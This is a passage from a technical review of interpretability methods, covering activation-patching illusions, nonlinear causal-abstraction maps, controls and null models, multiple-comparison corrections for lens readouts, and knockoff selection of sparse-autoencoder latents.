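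The 20% appears because the shortened direction wasn't scaled back to length 1, as patching along a direction requires. Once rescaled, it keeps the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the problem in this example, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the problem worse. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish this direction from the misleading one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, because the network has only one output. Without its disconnected part, the misleading direction also points along (0, 2, 1) and keeps the full effect. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions.

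Wu and colleagues also question the experiments because the direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of predictions, in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They consider this a failure to find anything. They point out that a large percentage reduction in the preference for the correct name can come from a very small change in its probability. If the probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would fall by about 50%.

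That warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2's preference was not small. The model favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction would bring this down to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment. Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that replaced one fact with another, such as changing the location of the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome". They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that many directions could make a model return one particular answer, and that finding such a direction need not reveal how the model recalls facts.

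Both sides agree on the algebra, and Wu and colleagues' own experiments gave similar accuracies for the block and the residual stream. They disagree about whether to describe the block as playing no part in the task or as containing two directions whose effects cancel, like the 0.5 and −0.5 in the two-entry example. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. They prefer the first description for GPT-2 because exact cancellation in so many blocks would be surprising, and because random weights give the same result. Those are good reasons, but they depend on treating the block as a meaningful unit.

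### When a part does more than the whole

Patching the whole activation is a useful comparison because it doesn't require choosing a direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that when we split an activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching along each one add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. This is exact for a linear output and approximate otherwise. Patching a single direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

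Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let g be the gradient, which records how much the output changes with each entry. To the same approximation, patching along d changes the output by (g · d)(d · Δ), and the largest possible value for one pair of inputs is

½(g · Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖).

In the two-entry example, Δ = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), so patching the whole activation has an effect of 0, and patching along the best direction, which lies halfway between Δ and g, has an effect of 0.5. In six small language models, patching along the average Δ or the average g had about 0.9 times the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching along the direction halfway between these two averages, which was found without any training, had 2.11 times the effect of patching the whole activation.

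DAS tends towards such directions because its usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the entire input, but on a set of film reviews, patching along a DAS direction moved the model's answer three times as far. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead. Across the six models, they also found that ordinary DAS produced an effect at 4,300 of the 4,630 places where patching the whole activation had no detectable effect.

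A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also report the effect of the whole activation at the same place. Even then, the comparison doesn't settle whether the direction is faithful. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%), and the misleading direction in their small network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

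### Any algorithm in any network

The patches described so far move activations along straight lines, but a model may store a variable nonlinearly. To allow for this, researchers can use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation h in new coordinates. They patch some coordinates of φ(h) and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In DAS, φ is a rotation.

Researchers can then test whether a network implements an algorithm. They choose a step in the algorithm, such as "are the first two inputs equal?", and assign it some of the new coordinates. They patch those coordinates in the network and make the corresponding change to the step in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm always give the same answer afterwards, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which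 the two answers agree.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
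- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can in effect look up the algorithm's output and select an activation that makes the network produce it. The map itself supplies the output, much as a nonlinear probe can compute a label that the model never computes.

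The theorem doesn't establish whether such a map can be learned from data, so the researchers tried to learn one. In one task, a network receives four vectors and must determine whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. They trained a small three-layer network to more than 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the alignment with an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results became much worse in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of these steps depended on the kind of map. On randomly initialised networks, which can't do the task, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

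They then used sentences like the one about Mary and John with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, while the most complex map scored close to 100% at every step tested, including before training.

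Some alignments failed. For an algorithm that copies the first of the four vectors, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. More importantly, accuracy on the name task was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find their order.

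### Are linear maps safe?

The case for linear maps is that they have much less capacity to solve the task themselves. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training, as we would expect if the map were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. If a model stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it.

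Linear maps that can stretch as well as rotate can join unrelated directions even more effectively than DAS. In the two-entry example, suppose the new coordinates are a and b − 2a. The base becomes (0, 0) and the source (1, −2). Patching only the first coordinate gives (1, 0), which converts back to a = 1 and b = 2. The output moves by 2, compared with at most 0.5 for a rotation.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used maps of this kind, which rotate the activation and then apply a linear map to two coordinates. They invented a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but they found a map that let them strongly affect the verb's number by patching the subject's gender. The map had connected a direction that separates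 men from women to another that controls the verb.

Their second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might keep track of whether to carry a one. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations, but the later researchers found it with the slightly more flexible map. When they removed the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy on addition was still 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. This makes it unlikely that the model depends on those dimensions, though it doesn't prove that they are unused, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

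Removing disconnected parts might not reveal such a map, because both directions can have real uses elsewhere in the model. *Parasite Features* suggests plotting the two dimensions instead. In both these cases, the inputs separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

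Philosophers of computation have long faced a similar problem. If any mapping from the states of a physical system to the states of a program is allowed, almost anything can count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists some partial safeguards, such as assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these don't fully prevent a map from passing its tests by being complex enough.

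### Controls for an intervention

Comparing the chosen direction with random ones shows whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. The changes must be equally strong, which can be measured in more than one way. *Steering Awareness* (2025) rescales vectors to the same length when it compares methods of extracting them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that vectors of the same length can change the output scores by different amounts, so it adjusts each vector to have the same largest effect on any token. Matching length is the natural choice when testing whether the direction matters, while matching the effect on the scores is better suited to testing what else the direction changes. For ablation, researchers should match how much of the activation they remove.

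Even a well-matched random direction is a weak baseline. In 768 dimensions, its cosine with the row for "dog" is typically about 0.04, so steering along the row itself changes the score for "dog" about 28 times as much, whatever the model does with the direction. The causal editing scores that Korznikov and colleagues report for partly random autoencoders suggest that random directions are also a weak baseline for a method that searches through many candidates.

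Shuffled labels are a better control for methods that learn from labelled examples. Researchers repeat the whole procedure with the shuffled labels, including any search, and rescale the resulting direction to the same strength as the original. CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, does something similar by reporting selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, DAS had two to three times the effect of patching the whole activation on a typical CausalGym task. But at seven of the nine model sizes, it was no more selective than patching the whole activation on the median task.

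But shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal the two-entry illusion, because *a* differs between inputs with and without the concept. The true labels therefore produce a direction that works, and shuffled labels don't. The same is true of the gender direction in Pythia.

A direction that is an artifact is less likely to predict behaviour that wasn't used to choose it. If Pythia chose verbs by gender, it would write plural verbs after "the woman" without any intervention. If Llama relied on the carry direction, removing it should damage addition. If the nonlinear maps captured how a model orders names, they should work on new names. All three predictions fail. Researchers should choose the prediction in advance, because some behaviours will change by chance if they test enough of them.

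Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream passed a test of this kind. They had trained it only on the model's final answers, but it had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.03. They also found that the earlier heads known to pass on the name's position write to the trained direction.

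## Which null model tests which claim?

A null model is a comparison case that lacks the structure researchers claim to have found. Random directions, shuffled labels and untrained networks can all serve as null models. Each removes something different, so beating one supports some claims but not others.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. They found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

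*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. The best-known early example in AI comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that matter most to a network's output. They found that a map can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomized, in which case it can't be explaining what the network learned.

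The position paper also reports a small dead salmon experiment of its own. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they checked whether the principal components correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some did, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

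The correlations are easy to correct for multiple testing. If researchers test 50 components at each of 12 layers with a threshold of 0.05, about 30 of the 600 tests will pass even when no component is related to sentiment. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00008 here. According to the paper, its correlations would probably not pass at that threshold. *Steerable but Not Decodable* applies the same correction to 12 correlations, which gives a threshold of 0.0042.

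The same correction might not remove the probe's result, because probes can score far above guessing on untrained networks, as Zhang and Bowman found when they probed for grammatical information.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They would then report the uncertainty and compare the result with null models. To do this, they run the same method on B null models and calculate

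p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 null models and about 0.01 with 100.

The study compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised networks, using three tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised networks. For the latitude and longitude of places, probes on the final layers of Pythia-160M beat those on the randomised networks.

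The sentiment result is consistent with BERT having learned something about sentiment. Averaging over a whole sentence gives the probe roughly the count of each word, which a random network preserves well, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. The paper also overstates its case in claiming that no dead salmon can survive a test against fully random weights. A test with a threshold of 0.05 passes up to one dead salmon in twenty, and testing every layer gives each one several chances to pass.

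Beating a null model also doesn't show which of two good explanations is right. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off B, the output still equals X, so the explanation that the network uses only A fits perfectly. The explanation that it uses only B fits just as well, and both would easily beat a random network. But if we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which the B-only explanation gets wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way. Two readout bases can also fit the same activations equally well, and comparing each with a null model won't distinguish them.

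### What each null model keeps and destroys

A null model is too weak for a claim if a result can beat it for reasons unrelated to the claim. It is too strong if it still contains what the claim is about, because even a true finding may fail to beat it.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests | Too weak if | Too strong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture and the text | What the layers learned | The model learned this structure | The random weights differ in scale from the trained ones | The claim is only that the activations contain some information |
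| Random or frozen dictionary | The activations, and the number and sparsity of latents | Some or all of what the SAE learned | The SAE found the model's own directions | Its directions ignore how the activations vary | The parts that still train can adapt to the model's features |
| Rank-matched random subspace | The number of dimensions | The choice of dimensions | These dimensions matter more than others | It holds much less of the activation | The information spreads so widely that any subspace holds some |
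| Covariance-matched noise | Averages, variances and correlations | Clusters, sparsity and any link to the text | The finding needs more than correlations | Real activations have extreme values that the noise lacks | The correlations are what the model learned |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples per label | The link between activations and labels | The method does more than fit noise | Wording alone predicts the label | With few examples, some shuffles nearly match the true labels |
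| Shuffled vocabulary rows | The directions and their scores | Which word goes with which direction | The words describe the activation | It replaces ordinary words with meaningless fragments | It replaces words with near-synonyms |
| Refit on other text | The model and the fitting method | The peculiarities of the first fitting corpus | The finding doesn't depend on that corpus | The new text is more of the same kind | The new text is too unlike the prompts for a good fit |
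| Text-only baseline | The text and the labels | The model's activations | The readout adds to what the text reveals | It only counts words, and the label depends on their order | It is itself a capable language model |

**Shuffles within groups.** Researchers can often strengthen a shuffle by restricting which items it can swap. He et al. trained probes to recognise categories of meaning from the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U. A probe could do well just because the words in a category are all common or all short, so they shuffled labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and row norm, and the same type of characters. They also trained a probe on those properties alone as another baseline. The same grouping would suit a test that shuffles vocabulary rows, since otherwise a list of ordinary words could beat a list of rare fragments whatever the activation contained.

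A researcher could run such a test by giving people ten passages and ten lists of top words and asking them which list belongs to which passage. If they match the real lists correctly much more often than lists with shuffled words, the words carry information about the passages.

A random direction matched only in length can be too weak a control to show that a fitted direction represents a person's role. Dawlah and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B along a direction fitted to make a person the one acting, which multiplied the odds that the model would name that person by about 2.6. A random direction of the same length barely changed the odds. But steering along a direction fitted for someone who wasn't in the sentence changed the gap between the two roles about twice as much as the first direction did, though both changes were tiny.

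They also had to adapt the shuffled-label control for one of their two methods. That method averages gradients from sentences with both roles and doesn't use the role labels, so shuffling the labels would leave the direction unchanged and be useless as a control. They randomly flipped the signs of the gradients instead.

On Qwen, the two ablations did not match in how much they changed the activation. This mismatch did not recur on the two Gemma models, where removing the lens directions changed the activation slightly less than removing a random subspace did. Researchers therefore have to compare the sizes of the two changes on each model.

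Korznikov and colleagues made two kinds of random dictionary. They drew the directions for the first kind uniformly, and for the second from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the model's activations, so that directions with more variance came up more often. The second kind is harder to beat, at least on reconstruction, because a dictionary can explain a good deal of variance just by having directions along which the activations vary.

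A null model can't test anything that it leaves unchanged. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) shuffles the words of a text, which preserves the covariance of their embeddings and therefore all the principal components. Any difference between the original and shuffled texts must then come from word order. For the same reason, this shuffle can't help decide whether a principal component is meaningful. A random walk is a more useful comparison for smooth curves in a PCA plot.

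**Refitting.** A refit isn't strictly a null model, because nothing guarantees that the claimed structure is absent from the new version. What it tests also depends on what changes between fits. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a lens for Qwen3-VL-8B on 1 to 1,000 prompts and compared the arrangement of word directions across layers. A broad division between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same result as 1,000. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't sampling noise. But adding more text of the same kind can't reveal a bias that all of it shares, such as the one that makes lenses fitted on English and Chinese text give words in different languages.

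### Is a random network a fair null?

SAEs trained on random transformers can have latents that are almost as easy to label as those from SAEs trained on trained transformers. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE like this may be describing the random network correctly rather than failing, because random layers could preserve or amplify the sparse structure of text, which the SAE then finds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly concedes that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the vectors for individual tokens and survives random layers. A layer that doesn't outperform the random network may therefore still contain that information. The paper addresses this by measuring how much the trained model adds.

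Whether a random network is a fair comparison depends on the claim. Anyone who claims that a model learned to work out grammar should be able to show a stronger result in the trained model than in a random network, which has learned nothing. A random network is the wrong null for the claim that an activation contains grammatical information, because that can be true of a random network too.

Even then, comparing a trained model with random layers may not be enough. In the test on place locations, the researchers kept Pythia's trained token vectors and randomised the layers above them. A probe had an R² of about 0.45 on the token vectors alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. A model that passed the token vectors along unchanged would beat the random layers without computing anything about geography, so researchers should also compare each layer with the token vectors. The trained model's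 final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, but random networks' scores vary so little that even a small improvement can amount to that many standard deviations.

Results also depend on how researchers randomise the weights. Heap and colleagues used random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. By several measures, these gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's untrained weights did, perhaps because training changes the scale of the weights. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the untrained one might mistake a difference in scale for a difference in what the model has learned.

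A random network is also a weaker baseline in some domains. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that in text, individual words are rare and already correspond to concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare, and no single move in the input corresponds to it, so an SAE on a random network has much less to find in chess.

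### How often would a word appear by chance?

Lens results have their own multiple-comparisons problem. The interactive display in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows the top word at every layer and token position, and users can pin words to follow their ranks across the grid. This is useful for exploring a model, but it gives every word many chances to appear.

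Suppose a model has 64 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the prompt is 30 tokens long. The grid has 64 × 30 = 1,920 cells, each with a list of the top ten tokens. If the ranks were random, with every token equally likely to take every place, a chosen word would be on any one list with probability 10/100,000, or 0.0001. The probability that it appears somewhere in the grid is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,920 ≈ 0.17.

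Researchers rarely look for only one word. Someone checking whether a model suspects a test might accept "fake", "fictional", "scenario" or any of a dozen others. With 20 acceptable words, the probability for each list rises to about 0.002, and the probability of at least one appearance is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1,920 ≈ 0.98.

We would expect a lens that produces only noise to give almost four appearances on an average prompt. If we choose the cells in advance and use one position and 35 layers, the probability that at least one of 20 words appears by chance falls to about 7%.

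These figures illustrate the problem, but they aren't the error rate of a real lens, because real ranks aren't uniform. Some tokens appear on the lists for many prompts and others almost never do, and which ones appear depends on the lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the logit lens's top predictions in early layers, probably because there are tens of thousands of them. With the tuned lens, very frequent tokens often come first. A word that appears on 1% of all lists regardless of the prompt is practically certain to appear on at least one of 1,920.

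Real ranks aren't independent either. The activation changes gradually from layer to layer, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar lists. If every block of eight layers had identical lists, the grid would contain only 240 different ones, and the probability for 20 words would fall from 98% to 38%. But a word that did appear by chance would then appear at eight layers in a row, which would look like a concept that persists across layers. Related words also tend to appear together, so five of them on one list are much weaker evidence than five separate appearances.

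Since these effects work in opposite directions, researchers have to measure the rate. They can search for the same words in the same cells on control prompts and use the formula for p given earlier. Suppose at least one of the 20 words appears on 60 of 100 control prompts. Finding one on the prompt of interest then gives a p of 61/101, or 0.60, which is no evidence. If they count appearances instead, and only 3 of the control prompts have at least as many as the prompt of interest, p is 4/101, or 0.04.

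The control prompts should resemble the real one in everything except the point at issue. If the real prompt is a dramatic story that might be a test, recipes would be a poor control, because any dramatic story could make "fictional" appear in the readout. Similar stories without the signs of a test would be better. If researchers choose the words after seeing the readout, they have to choose words the same way on the control prompts, or test the original words on new prompts.

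*Silent Dissent* (2026) studies whether language models that give in to a majority still represent the premise they started with. For each case, it measures how often a relevant name is among the lens's top 100 tokens, then subtracts the rate for a control name. It reads only the last token of the prompt, over a range of layers fixed in advance. A name with several words counts as present if any of them ranks highly, so the comparison is fairest when both names have the same number of words.

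### Knockoffs for autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale. If none of an SAE's 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still correlate with it at p < 0.05. The Bonferroni correction would prevent nearly all of these false positives, but it would also miss many real relationships. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the latents they select.

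Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but the researcher generates it without using the labels, so it can't tell us anything about them that the real latents don't. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the latents and their knockoffs together. Each latent j gets the score

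Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, and the score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the method selects every latent that scores at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

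(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE on one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents tested passed it. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower. The lowest score was −0.445, so chance alone can apparently produce differences of around 0.4. Latents with scores near the maximum of 1.553 are therefore much safer discoveries than those just above the threshold.

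The 10% false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 latents are false. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that imitate the latents accurately, and Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, which a normal distribution can't reproduce. If the classifier can use that difference, the real false discovery rate may be higher than 10%.

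The method needs more examples than latents, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 latents with the highest average activation, or 1.6% of the total. This probably left out rare latents, such as one that responds only to sarcasm. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents tested carry no information about sentiment, but failing to pass the threshold doesn't show that a latent lacks this information. If two latents both respond to praise, the classifier may use only one of them, and the other can fail even though it tracks sentiment just as well.

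Enkhbayar acknowledges that a selected latent is only associated with sentiment, and that testing whether the model uses it would require an intervention. The association also may not depend on anything the model learned. An SAE trained on a random network could have a latent for "awful", and knockoffs should select it, because "awful" predicts a bad review. To rule this out, researchers would have to run the whole procedure on a random network too.
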